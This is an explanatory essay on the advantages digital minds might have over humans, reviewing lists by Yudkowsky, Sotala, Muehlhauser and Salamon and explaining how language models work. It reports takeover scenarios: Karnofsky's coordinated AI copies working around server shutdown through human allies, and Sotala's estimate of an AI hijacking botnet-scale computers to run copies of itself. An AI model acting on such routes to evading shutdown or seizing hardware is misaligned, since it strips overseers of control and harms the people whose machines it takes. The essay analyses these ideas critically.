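# The advantages of digital minds over humans: the lists of 2007 to 2014 and what trained neural networks have kept of them

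## Digital minds, designed programs and trained networks

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. This includes a human brain simulated in software, a thinking program that engineers write from scratch and, if "mind" is used loosely, the language models behind today's chatbots. Between 2007 and 2014 several writers, including the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, listed advantages that such a mind would have over a human one. People can copy a program, edit it and move it to faster hardware, which they can't do with a brain. The writers were mostly thinking of simulated brains and carefully designed programs, but engineers went on to build AI by training neural networks instead.

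The definition in the first sentence comes from one of those lists, Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012). Some later work uses the term more narrowly, for computer systems capable of subjective experience. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts about digital minds in this sense, and the median respondent put the chance that they are possible in principle at 90%. Whether a machine has subjective experience matters a great deal for how people ought to treat it, but much less for the advantages discussed here, because a program without it could still outnumber or outpace people.

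### Emulated, designed, trained

The most literal kind of digital mind is the emulation, also called an upload. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe making one by scanning a particular brain's structure in detail and building from the scan a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. They distinguish this from a simulation, which only has to match the brain's outward behaviour. Suppose that the brain's state x changes by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I stands for the inputs, and that its behaviour is O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with state X and rule F simulates the brain if it starts from a matching state and then gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is also the same rule as f under a one-to-one matching between the model's states and the brain's.

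A language model trained on a person's diary would differ from an emulation of that person's brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) point out in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that such a model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make up a plausible answer, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains too little information to determine what its writer's brain was like.

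Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesised that people could emulate a brain without understanding it. The makers would need only a complete database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part affects its neighbours. The copy could then run and think even if its makers did not know why it was intelligent.

For humans this remains a thought experiment. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped down to its synapses is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, by Zanichelli and colleagues' count. That is less than a ten-thousandth of one per cent of the brain, and of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it, people had fully checked the tracing of 104 neurons. Mapping all the connections among a brain's 86 billion neurons is far beyond what is technically or economically feasible, according to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human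 brain?*, a September 2026 summary of a review that one of its researchers led. Claims to have uploaded smaller brains need care too. In March 2026 the head of the company Eon Systems seemed to confirm that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and millions of people saw the posts. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objected that the simulated body already contained routines for walking and grooming, which the brain model only switched on. Signals from a random number generator, fed into the same body, could also have passed for a fly. The objection seems right to me, because behaviour that random signals can produce is not evidence that the brain model works.

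A designed AI is a program whose makers wrote its workings and understand them. Sotala used the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, and he allowed that it might have little or no resemblance to the human psyche. He also noted that designers could deliberately make it easy to understand and modify, and that it might even read its own design documents. An old-fashioned chess program is a simple example of a designed program. To make it give bishops more weight, the programmer finds the line that sets the value of a bishop and changes the number. Nobody has built a designed AI with general abilities.

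Engineers built trained networks, AIs whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted automatically on data. They choose the network's layout and write the training procedure, but not the rules the finished network follows. Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, compares the process to growing something rather than building it (Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*). A trained network has no line of code that sets the value of a bishop. Its makers can read every number in it, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain, and still not know what a given number is for. Like Sandberg and Bostrom's emulation, it can work without anyone understanding why, although it is not a copy of any person.

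### Why anyone counted the advantages

Sotala was more interested in optimization power than in intelligence. He borrowed a definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Optimization power is the broader ability to achieve goals by any means, so it also depends on the agent's allies and resources and on its ability to get more of them. A brilliant castaway therefore has less optimization power than a dull heir to a shipping company.

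Sotala calls a factor an advantage if it may lead digital minds to accumulate more optimization power than humans, and a disadvantage if it may lead them to accumulate less. He feared that digital minds might, as a group, come to hold more of this power than humanity while pursuing very different goals, so the number of digital minds is as relevant as the intelligence of each one.

In the Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky supposes that around 2036 somebody trains a single AI system that can do roughly any intellectual task a person could do remotely from a computer, but no better than people do. Training such a system takes vastly more computing than running it, so on Karnofsky's estimates the hardware used for training could afterwards run several hundred million copies for about a year each. This is more than a thousand times the staff of Google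 or Intel, and roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more machines, or research how to run more copies on the machines they had.

None of the copies needs to be a genius for this to be alarming, but the argument depends at least as much on their being on the same side as on their number. Karnofsky assumes that they are. He asks the reader to imagine that the systems, for whatever reason, coordinate to overthrow humanity, and leaves the reasons for other posts. Without that assumption, several hundred million copies doing unrelated jobs for different customers are just a workforce. An obvious objection is that people could switch the servers off. Karnofsky thinks that a population of that size would probably find a way around this, for instance by recruiting human allies to rent property and servers for it, but he admits that the details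 are speculative, and they are much less certain than the arithmetic.

Faster thinking multiplies the output of a large workforce. A worker who thinks ten times as fast as a colleague, and never has to wait for anything, does a decade of the colleague's work in a year. Amodei's "powerful AI" combines speed with numbers. A computing cluster of the size he projects for about 2027 would run millions of instances of one model, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though he adds that slow laboratories or software might hold them back. He also assumes that each instance is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, so he assumes more than Karnofsky does.

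### How a language model works

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. The network consists of layers of simple arithmetic that use numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Before training, both the weights and the model's output are random.

Training consists of guessing the next token, over and over. Suppose that the text runs "The capital of France is" and the untrained network gives the correct continuation, "Paris", a probability of 0.10. A standard measure of the error is the negative logarithm of that probability, L = −ln(0.10), or about 2.30. Calculus then yields, for every weight w, the rate at which the error would change if that weight moved slightly. The training program shifts each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

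w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. After the step, "Paris" might have a probability of 0.12 and the error might be 2.12. Developers repeat this procedure, called gradient descent, across trillions of tokens, and nobody decides what a particular weight should do.

After training, the weights are fixed and the model can be used. The software splits the text so far into tokens and turns them into lists of numbers. Each layer combines information from different places in the text and passes the result to the next layer, and the last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and starts the next pass. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes about 500 passes, one after another.

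A model's context is the text and other input it can draw on while it works. This includes the instructions, the user's messages, any documents supplied, and the model's own output so far. An instance is one running copy of the model with its own context. When the instance stops, its context is lost unless someone has saved it.

Two instances of one model are answering customers of a travel agency. The first has in its context that Ana flies to Lisbon on 3 May, and the second that Ben flies to Oslo on 9 June. When both customers type "When do I leave?", the first instance answers 3 May and the second 9 June, although their weights are identical. Swapping the contexts would swap the answers. If both instances are closed without saving anything, the model keeps no information about Ana or Ben, because neither conversation changed the weights. Two instances that start with the same context can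 also produce different text, since the software usually picks tokens with some randomness. Each chosen token is added to the context, so from then on the difference between the instances is in their contexts.

To change every future instance at once, developers have to change the weights. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished network further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as worked legal problems or examples of polite refusals. Every instance started from the new weights has the change, but those still running on the old weights don't. Amodei imagines subpopulations of a model, each fine-tuned for a different kind of task.

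This arrangement makes it hard to say how many minds there are. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) compares several things a model's "I" might refer to, including the weights, the single instance and the whole family of related models. On the instance view, a second process running the same context is a different individual, while on the family view a model and its successors are one self. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, leave open a similar question about digital minds in general, which is whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. How many minds the copies count as matters less for optimization power than what they can do and whether they cooperate.

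Some of the advantages on the old lists come from running on a computer and need no theory of how the mind works, while others may depend on somebody understanding the mind's design. Shulman and Bostrom observe that exact and rapid copying is one of the most basic features of software. A file of weights can be copied like any other file, though running the copy requires hardware. Sotala himself warned that overcoming biases, designing new mental faculties, perfect cooperation, better communication and the transfer of skills all rely, to differing degrees, on digital minds being easy to understand and modify. He treated understanding and modifying as a pair, but fine-tuning lets developers alter a network that they do not understand, which makes his warning harder to apply than it looked in 2012.

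## 2007 to 2012: the long lists by Yudkowsky and Sotala

The earliest of the long lists comes near the end of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), which came out in a book in 2007. Yudkowsky mostly describes the parts that a general intelligence would need, before turning to what a machine with those parts could do that people can't. He expected this question to sound audacious, given how badly earlier predictions about AI had gone. He therefore wrote of "minds in general", and left open whether any particular project could build a mind with these advantages, or do so within fifty years.

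Yudkowsky had in mind what he called seed AI, an AI designed to understand, modify and repeatedly improve itself. He expected its makers to plan its subsystems deliberately, and he did not see neural networks as a route to such a mind. People could train a network on any problem where answers could be improved gradually enough for the available computing power, but he regarded that as a useful tool and not as general intelligence.

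### The ledger of 2002

Yudkowsky began with humans' advantages. Compared with the AIs of 2002, humans were flexible and generally intelligent, with years of real-world experience and about 10¹⁴ synapses working in parallel. He thought humans would probably have four further advantages over any AI on the hardware then expected. The brain did far more computation than any supercomputer, counting each signal at a synapse as about one arithmetic operation. Neurons had built-in support for recognising and completing patterns, which could take an enormous amount of computation to simulate. Evolution had refined the simpler levels of the brain more than a team of programmers could refine the simpler levels of an AI. Humans also had a long history of functioning as intelligent beings, which no AI had.

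Computer programs have four definite advantages over humans. They don't get bored by repetition. They don't lose track of a long task because they are distracted or their short-term memory is full. They run through long sequences of simple steps far faster than neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second. People can also configure them completely.

Yudkowsky warned against assuming that an AI inherits all four just because it runs on a computer. He wrote that a real AI is no more a computer program than a human is a cell. Amoebas and many kinds of human cell reproduce by splitting in two, but people don't. Similarly, a mind could make mistakes in long division while running on a chip that performs billions of flawless calculations, because the mistakes arise at a higher level of organization than the chip's arithmetic.

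### Ten advantages of minds in general

Yudkowsky's list begins with the possibility of new senses, and his main example is a sense for code. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter who lacks even a visual cortex and has to place one pixel at a time. People write software by abstract reasoning instead, and he took the fragility of their programs as evidence of how poorly this suits them. Sotala later explained that the new sense would have to recognise when different programs do the same job, as human vision recognises a blue object as blue under yellow or red light, even though the light reaching the eye is different. For example, one program for the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, might call itself to find the two earlier numbers, while another loops and keeps a running pair. A programmer has to work out that they do the same job, but a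 mind with a "codic cortex" would perceive it. Yudkowsky thought that an AI with this sense might beat humans at programming before it matched their general intelligence.

He also thought the human mind was poorly designed for introspection. People can remember a birthday party but not the hippocampus storing the memory. They can think about their thoughts, but they can't observe or adjust how attention shifts between subjects, how a skill gets stronger with practice, or how the brain encodes a concept. A mind with better access could notice that a certain mental process tends to produce useful ideas in certain situations, and then give that process more computing power in those situations.

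He called a related advantage the blending of deliberate and automatic processes. Humans have little ability to divert brainpower from one subsystem to another. A mind of another design might run a routine line of thought in a simplified, faster form. It might also write new code and build it into its intuition, as if the chess champion Garry Kasparov could add a computer's search through possible moves to his feel for the board.

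A brain also has a maximum size typical of its species, whereas an AI could absorb new hardware. In Yudkowsky's comparison, the human prefrontal cortex took about five million years of evolution to grow roughly sixfold relative to what one would expect in a primate. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows sixfold in 1.5 × log₂(6), or about 3.9 years. A project need not wait that long, because an impressive result could attract money for a machine hundreds of times as large. Yudkowsky conceded that intelligence depends more on software than on hardware, and his comparison doesn't show how much more intelligent a mind becomes with six times the computing power.

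Yudkowsky coined the word "agglomerativity" for the ability of minds to combine. He thought advanced AIs could probably communicate at much higher bandwidth than humans, and could share thoughts, memories and skills in the form in which the mind stores them. A human expert has to put a skill into words, and the student has to rebuild it from the words and from practice. If AIs could skip both steps, the distinction between a group and an individual might be a peculiarity of humans. Yudkowsky even suggested that no project would ever choose to divide its hardware among several AIs. He argued that people work in groups because nobody can build one big human, and that although six humans have a fair advantage over one, a single human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees.

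Yudkowsky uses "massive serialism" to mean the speed at which computers take steps one after another. Even the simplest human thought is limited by neurons that fire 200 times a second, while a chip in 2002 already performed billions of steps a second. The brain makes up for this by having many neurons work at once, and a chip has to use some of its speed to imitate them. A chip that takes two billion steps a second could update ten million simulated neurons 200 times each second, if each update took a single step. But ten million real neurons can't combine to take two billion successive steps in a second. Yudkowsky therefore expected routine, uncreative thinking to speed up by orders of magnitude, but thought it merely possible that an AI's entire intelligence would run substantially faster than a person's.

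Three of the remaining items are more general. The first is that computer hardware has strengths that neurons lack, such as very precise calculation and the ability to save an exact state and restore it. The second is that a designed mind could do without drives that suited our ancestors but now get in our way. He joked that if people could edit their own source code, they would enjoy lettuce as much as chocolate and turn down their boredom when doing their taxes. The third is that a designed mind could have features that evolution never tried. For example, a programmer can combine two changes that are useful together even if each would be harmful alone, which evolution can't do.

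Yudkowsky's ten items do not include copying a whole mind. The closest he came was to mention saving exact states, and only as a strength of the hardware. He was thinking about a single mind that grows in the way the tenth item describes.

### Weak and strong self-improvement

Yudkowsky distinguished weak self-improvement from strong. In the weak kind, an unchanging process works on a growing stock of material. Human culture is an example, because each generation inherits more knowledge and finds it easier to add to, while human brains have hardly changed. In the strong kind, the improvements also improve whatever is making them. Sotala gave the example of an AI that gets better at recognising patterns and so notices inefficiencies in its own workings. Removing them frees up processing time, which the AI uses to find more.

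It does not follow that the process takes off. If an AI has rewritten only a few small parts of itself, Yudkowsky reasoned, the second round of improvements will be small, and a second round need not lead to a third. A simple model makes the point. Let the first improvement have size 1, and let every improvement make possible another one r times as large. If r is less than 1, the total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

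With r = 0.5, all the rounds together add up to only twice the original gain. With r at 1 or above, the improvements continue until something else stops them. Sotala (2010), in *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening*, compared this to a chain reaction that might or might not "go critical". Neither writer offered a way to estimate r.

Yudkowsky also described stages in the partnership between an AI and its programmers. At first the AI helps no more than an optimizing compiler, the standard software that turns a program into faster machine instructions. Next it can improve a handful of its own components. In the third stage it does a significant part of the work, although the programmers' creativity still drives nearly all the progress. In the fourth, both sides make the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are better at it or have more time. He ended his list there because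 he thought AI researchers treated anything beyond it as taboo, but he added that the next two stages were obvious, with the AI's contribution first equaling the humans' and then exceeding it. In his account, recursive self-improvement begins only once somebody has built a system with real intelligence, so it can't be a shortcut to building one.

Eric Baum, the author of *What Is Thought?*, could see no real difference between weak and strong self-improvement. He argued that culture has improved thinking itself. People discovered the axiomatic method in mathematics and passed it on in language, and those who learned it could reason in ways that their ancestors could not. Yudkowsky replied in a mailing-list message of July 2006, headed *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*. He invited Baum to try thinking his neurons into running at 200 megahertz instead of 200 hertz, or thinking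 his mind onto a hundred times as much brain. He admitted that this was an unfair jab but thought it a valid one. On his view, better methods help people make better use of a brain that nobody built and nobody can rebuild.

It is valid for hardware. For the brain's built-in software, which he thought was probably more important, he merely expected that equally large improvements must be possible because evolution is such a clumsy designer. In the same message he withdrew some of the language he had used in 2002. He would no longer explain intelligence by calling it complex, which he now thought explained as little as calling it magical, and he would describe the growth of culture as accelerating but not as exponential. He kept the distinction between weak and strong self-improvement, but now claimed only that it should be possible to build some minds that improve themselves strongly.

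### Sotala's hardware and self-improvement advantages

Sotala's 2012 paper lists twelve items in four categories: hardware, self-improvement, co-operation and human handicaps. It keeps most of Yudkowsky's advantages but shifts the emphasis from one growing mind to a population of minds. Sotala had already suggested in a shorter 2010 paper that it might be right to compare an AI to a society of perfectly coordinated agents rather than to a lone genius against humanity. That paper listed copying under "other advantages from software", whereas the 2012 paper makes it the first of four co-operative advantages.

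The first of the two hardware items is serial speed. A mind that runs 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month on them every year, which would be enough to outcompete a mind of equal skill and resources. If digital researchers developed faster computers and then ran on them, each generation of hardware could take less time than the one before, until the time needed to physically build the machines became the bottleneck.

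The second item is parallel power, meaning more processors at work simultaneously, together with more memory. Sotala noted that computers were by then getting more parallel and not much faster in sequence, and this matters because of a formula known as Amdahl's law. If n processors can share a fraction f of a task, and the rest has to happen in sequence, then the task runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

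Suppose a job takes one processor ten hours, and nine hours of that work can be shared out, so that f = 0.9. With 1,000 processors, the nine hours shrink to about half a minute, but the remaining hour does not shrink, so the job runs only about 9.9 times as fast. Even a million processors would make it less than 10 times as fast. If 99% of the work can be shared, 1,000 processors make the job about 91 times as fast. The gain from adding processors therefore depends heavily on how much of thinking has to happen in order.

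The law is hard to reconcile with a figure in Sotala's earlier paper, which describes AI systems that might think 25 years' worth of thoughts in about eight seconds. Such a mind would have to run a hundred million times as fast as a brain, so the figure treats all the computing power of a very large machine as if it were speed. The earlier paper does mention that computing power was growing mostly through parallelism. The 2012 paper does not repeat the figure.

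Extra processors are still useful when the problem can grow. The computer scientist John Gustafson had pointed out that more data usually enlarges the part of the work that processors can share, but not the sequential part. When Sotala posted a draft, *Relative advantages of uploads, artificial general intelligences, and other digital minds*, one reader commented that 1,000 processors may do no better than two or three on a kilobyte of data, but that on a petabyte, adding processors keeps helping for a long time. In the ten-hour example, the 1,000 processors could spend nine hours on the shared part instead of half a minute, and do 9,000 hours' worth of it. Sotala thought that extra parallel power might therefore act like a larger working memory. The mind would follow more trains of thought at once and consider more in each decision, but wouldn't decide any sooner.

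The three items in the self-improvement category are better algorithms, new mental modules and editable motivation. Sotala had good evidence that better algorithms can bring large gains in software generally. A standard production-planning problem could be solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000. But people understood these algorithms, and the problem had a precise mathematical statement. Nobody had shown that the algorithms of a mind would be as easy to improve.

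A mental module, such as human face recognition, is a part of a mind that specialises in one kind of information. Specialised methods can exploit regularities that a general method has to ignore. A mind that kept designing modules for new tasks might therefore overtake biological minds even without better hardware, especially if one of its modules was good at designing others.

As for motivation, a designed AI might never get bored. An emulation could save a copy of itself while rested and keen, and restart from that copy whenever it tired, an idea Sotala took from Carl Shulman's work on emulations. But a mind that can edit its motives can also ruin them. In Sotala's example, an emulation distressed by the death of its friends gives itself the delusion that they are still alive. This is wireheading, in which a mind changes itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it is not,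 and afterwards it may not want to be repaired.

### Copies, wages and free riders

Raising a child in the United States cost between 216,000 and 252,000 dollars over 18 years, according to the figures that Sotala used, and the grown child may need further training before doing productive work. Copying a digital mind costs nothing beyond access to the hardware to run it. To see how far one mind might spread, Sotala combined some published figures with assumptions of his own. Some 290,000 home computers in a volunteer computing project together managed about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The largest networks of hijacked computers, by one study, had about 350,000 members. He assumed that an AI could take over as many machines as the best criminals of the day, that personal computers would become a hundred times as powerful, and that a mind would need 10¹³ operations a second. The sum then goes:

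10¹⁵ / 290,000 ≈ 3.4 × 10⁹ operations a second for each computer

3.4 × 10⁹ × 100 × 350,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second in all

1.2 × 10¹⁷ / 10¹³ ≈ 12,000 copies

Sotala called the estimate relatively conservative, but the result depends almost entirely on the last number, which nobody knew. The estimates he cited for an AI ranged from 10¹¹ operations a second (or even less), which would give 1.2 million copies, to 10¹⁴, which would give 1,200. An emulation has to reproduce the biology in detail and would need at least 10¹⁸ by the estimate he used, so the whole network could not run even one. His estimate of the number of copies also holds only if one mind can run across about 29 separate home computers without loss. The 2010 paper raised the question of how much bandwidth a coordinated group of copies would need, but left it open because it was difficult to estimate.

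A digital mind could also multiply legally, by earning money to buy hardware. Following the economist Robin Hanson, Sotala expected copying to continue until a copy's wage fell to the cost of running it. Each copy would then be poor, but the copies together would control a great deal of wealth. Whether they could use it would depend on how well they co-operated.

Large groups of selfish people co-operate badly even when they all want the same thing, as the economist Mancur Olson showed in 1965. The problem arises with public goods, which benefit everyone in the group whether or not they helped to pay. Suppose 10,000 equal firms would all profit from a new law, and every $100 spent on lobbying for it brings the industry $500. A firm that spends $100 gets back only five cents, because the $500 is split among all 10,000 firms. Each firm therefore keeps its money and hopes the others will pay,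 so nobody lobbies, although each would have come out $400 ahead if all of them had paid $100.

In general, a selfish member contributes only if s × B > c, where s is the member's share of the group's benefit, B is that total benefit, and c is the cost of contributing. In this example, s would have to exceed one fifth. This is why small groups often do better than large ones, and why one giant company may lobby for its whole industry while the small firms benefit without contributing.

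Sotala thought digital minds could escape the problem if they had no self-interest. Evolution made humans selfish because selfish organisms were more likely to survive and breed, but a designer could leave selfishness out. An agent that cares only about the common goal counts the full $500 as a gain, whoever receives it. In the formula, s is then 1 however large the group gets. A group of such minds would have no defectors and could save the cost of contracts, audits and police. Sotala thought this was most likely where a mind has many copies, since losing one would not seriously threaten their shared purpose.

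This argument depends mostly on the absence of self-interest and very little on copying. If a man wants *himself* to be rich, each of his copies wants a different person to be rich, and 10,000 of them are in the same position as the 10,000 firms. Sotala accepted that emulations might co-operate no better than people do now, in which case a huge population of poor copies could even be a disadvantage. Following Shulman, he suggested copying an emulation that accepts its own deletion as long as other copies survive. The copies could then form a "superorganism" whose members make large sacrifices for one another. Even an unselfish AI has some reason to protect itself, because it can only work towards its goals while it exists, but this reason weakens when a copy can carry on the work.

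Two copies with the same goals can still hinder each other by mistake if they have different information. Sotala's next item, superior communication, could reduce such mistakes. People misunderstand each other partly because they associate different concepts with the same word. Copies start with nearly identical concepts, so they should have less trouble. A mind might also have a module that simulates how various listeners could interpret a message and adds caveats to rule out the wrong readings. The last co-operative advantage is the transfer of skills. If a skill forms a self-contained part of a mind, one mind could learn it and pass that part on to all the others.

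### Human handicaps

The fourth category lists flaws in human thinking instead of strengths of digital minds. For example, when asked how much a company will have grown in five years, people tend to answer the easier question of how fast it has been growing so far. They can correct for this, but doing so takes deliberate effort. Sotala supposed that a digital mind could edit the shortcut directly, and that a designed AI might never have it. Some biases, including overconfidence, are weaker in people with higher general intelligence, which he took as a sign that these biases come partly from limited computing power.

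People also tend to imagine other minds as human, even when explicitly told not to. Early on, a designed AI might understand people just as badly as they understood it. Sotala expected this handicap to become one-sided if digital minds could easily change themselves, because humans would be learning to predict minds that kept changing. His third, more speculative handicap was that human reasoning may have evolved to reach socially useful beliefs, such as an inflated confidence that attracts allies. If that is largely right, a mind without this bias could be immensely better at finding correct theories.

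### The two questions Sotala left open

Sotala thought that how quickly any of this would happen depended on how fast hardware improves and how modifiable minds are. On the first question, he warned of a hardware overhang. If the software for digital minds arrives long after computers are powerful enough to run them, far more hardware will be available than the first such minds need. His warning about understanding and modifying minds, which covers six advantages, concerns the second question. The table shows which items he tied to each question. It merges the three human handicaps into one row because he treated them together at this point.

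| Advantage | Rests on hardware growth | Rests on modifiable minds |
|---|---|---|
| Serial speed | Entirely | No |
| Parallel power and memory | Entirely | Yes |
| Better algorithms | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| New mental modules | Gains from it | Yes |
| Editable motivation | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Copying | Gains from it | No |
| Perfect co-operation | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Superior communication | Gains from it | Yes |
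| Transfer of skills | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Freedom from human biases | Gains from it | Yes |

Parallel power belongs in the last column because, by Amdahl's law, a mind gets little from a thousand extra processors unless somebody can reorganise it to use them. It is odd that Sotala tied better algorithms and edited motives to neither question. He had written earlier in the paper that a mind must understand its own architecture before it can sensibly modify itself, so both items ought to depend on modifiability as much as anything does. This was probably an oversight, because he writes in his conclusion that nearly all the advantages other than hardware and copying rely on modifiability.

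The AI researcher Richard Loosemore had argued in 2007 that it might be impossible to understand minds this way. In some systems, the behaviour of the whole can't be worked out from the rules that the parts follow. One example is the Game of Life, in which squares on a grid switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. Some patterns of squares crawl across the grid, although the rules contain nothing about movement, and in general the only way to find out what a pattern will do is to run it. If intelligence is like this, nobody can calculate which parts would produce the behaviour they want, and a digital mind that read its own source code would be no better able to do so than its programmers.

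Sotala answered that self-improvement would then be slower but still possible, because a mind could systematically explore designs related to its own. This is a large concession, since trial and error takes many attempts and gives no assurance about side effects. But the answer is reasonable, and it is close to Loosemore's own advice to AI researchers to build many systems and find out by experiment how their mechanisms affect performance. Copying makes such experiments easier. Sotala imagined a mind making thousands or even millions of copies of itself, trying a different change in each, testing them over a long period and deleting those that were worse or no better. So Loosemore's objection is much weaker against blind search with good tests than against redesign from theory.

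A related question is whether intelligence has a compact theory, as gravity does, or consists of many separate tricks. Sotala thought that if it consists of separate tricks, improving a mind might be difficult and slow, even for the mind itself.

### Organizations and decisive advantages

Another objection is that these advantages are real but not new. In a 2010 conference paper that Sotala discusses, Bach argued that corporations, governments, churches and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, and that AI would make them more powerful still, a change of degree rather than kind. The sociologist James Hughes similarly said, in a talk published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), that he believes in greater-than-human intelligence partly because he sees it every day in organizations. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson sounds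 more worried in her 2018 blog post *living with agi*. She thinks that the real effect of AI is on what governments, corporations and neighbourhoods can do, and that stories about machines competing with humanity distract from it.

Sotala replied that organizations have few of the advantages on his list. An organization can add people to work in parallel, but it can't make any of them think faster. Procedures such as peer review counter some biases, while group loyalty introduces others. Organizations can't copy their members or design new mental modules for them. Olson's collective action problem also makes organizations less efficient as they grow and lets small interest groups capture them.

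The LessWrong post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* took Bach's side in the dispute. Its author had put the point to Luke Muehlhauser, who answered that organizations are made of people and so have people's limits, including the size of their skulls, whereas an AI's hardware could fill a warehouse. The post replies that many organizations already own such warehouses, and that they improve their own ability to think by buying computers, hiring analysts and funding AI research. One commenter objected that organizations suffer severely from diminishing returns, and another replied that they rule the world anyway.

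Sotala's reply holds for organizations that consist only of humans. It is weaker for a company that runs 12,000 copies of a digital mind, because that company also has the advantages of copying and speed, and perhaps of co-operation. Bach could say that such a company is still an organization, only a stronger one. The matter depends on whether people would still direct the company, which can't be determined from a list of advantages or a definition of "organization".

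In a 2013 post for the IEET, John Danaher, a legal scholar and philosopher, asked what the list would prove if it were right. He gave the name "Decisive Advantage Thesis" to the claim that future AIs could have significant, possibly decisive, advantages over humans, and traced how two larger arguments depend on it. He called any AI of greater than human intelligence "AI+", a label he had adopted from the philosopher David Chalmers in an earlier post, *The Singularity: Overview and Framework* (2012).

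One of the larger arguments predicts an intelligence explosion, in which each AI designs a more intelligent successor. This requires machines that are better than people at designing machines. The other is a doomsday argument. If something vastly more powerful than humanity has goals that conflict with ours, doom is likely to follow. Any AI+ is likely to be vastly more powerful than we are, and likely to have such goals, so an AI+ probably means doom. The thesis supplies the premise about power, without which an unfriendly AI would be no more alarming than an unfriendly person.

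Danaher found Sotala's case for the thesis reasonably powerful but doubted some of the items. He thought that some operations intelligence needs might not run in parallel. He also wondered whether perfect co-operation was as simple as it sounded, since even ants do not co-operate perfectly, and some capacity for self-interest might be a "good trick" that any superintelligent machine would adopt. His main criticism was that the advantages have to be of the right kind. An AI might communicate superbly and never tire without being any better at designing AIs. He thought the doomsday argument was stronger than the argument for an intelligence explosion, because it is roughly clear how co-operative advantages would give a group power, but that both needed more work.

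He took the explosion to require machines that beat people in every mental ability relevant to building AI. That is a stronger condition than the arguments need, because several hundred million copies of a human-level researcher, as in Karnofsky's scenario, might get the same work done. Sotala also didn't think the danger depends on an explosion. He thought that sudden takeoffs had perhaps had too much attention, and described slower routes to the same trouble. Digital minds might stay weak for years, or form coalitions that kept one another in check, until a breakthrough in hardware or software upset the balance.

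## 2012 to 2014: the short list that Bostrom made standard

In 2012, the same year as Sotala's list, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, a Californian non-profit that studied the risks of advanced AI, published a shorter list of seven advantages. It appeared in their chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, in Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012). They argued that there was a significant probability of human-level AI within the century, and that machines far more intelligent than people could follow. The list connects the two claims by giving reasons why AI would not stop at the human level.

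### Seven advantages and the copy clan

Muehlhauser and Salamon's seven items are increased computational resources, communication speed, increased serial depth, duplicability, editability, goal coordination and improved rationality.

The item on computational resources compares skulls with warehouses, as Muehlhauser also did in the dispute over organizations. It was hard to reconcile with his and Salamon's definition of intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. When Muehlhauser asked for comments in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’*, one reader objected that extra hardware would then add power but not intelligence, since a mind that doubled both its power and its hardware would have the same ratio as before. Another reader suggested comparing minds that have the same actions open to them. Having the money to bribe the examiner would not make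 someone more intelligent at solving a puzzle, but a bigger brain would help him choose better among the actions open to everyone. This answers the objection, though a further reply pointed out that the distinction is blurry, since a person who lost both hands would get worse at many problems that have nothing to do with hands.

On communication speed, Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote that nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second or less, while software can move to faster hardware. A commenter found this confused, because signals in most computers already travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, and people who call a computer fast usually mean that it takes many steps per second. The commenter could see that quicker signals would speed up an AI's reactions, but could not see what else they would do for it.

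Increased serial depth is the advantage Sotala called serial speed. Editability applies to both emulations and designed AIs. Experimenters could change how readily an emulation's simulated neurons fire, and programmers might edit a transparent AI through its source code. Muehlhauser and Salamon used "improved rationality" to mean that a machine could have consistent goals and carry out the best plan, however tedious.

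Their best example concerns copying. A worker who takes a course improves only her own work, but if one AI becomes 10% better at earning money per dollar of hardware, its owners can replace all the others with copies of it. Suppose that 1,000 AIs each earn $100 a day on identical machines, and one of them works out how to earn $110. If they were people, their total daily earnings would rise from $100,000 to $100,010, but with copying they rise to $110,000. Ten such discoveries would multiply earnings by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. This assumes the thousandth copy can earn as much from a discovery as the first, which would be false if the discovery were a single underpriced share.

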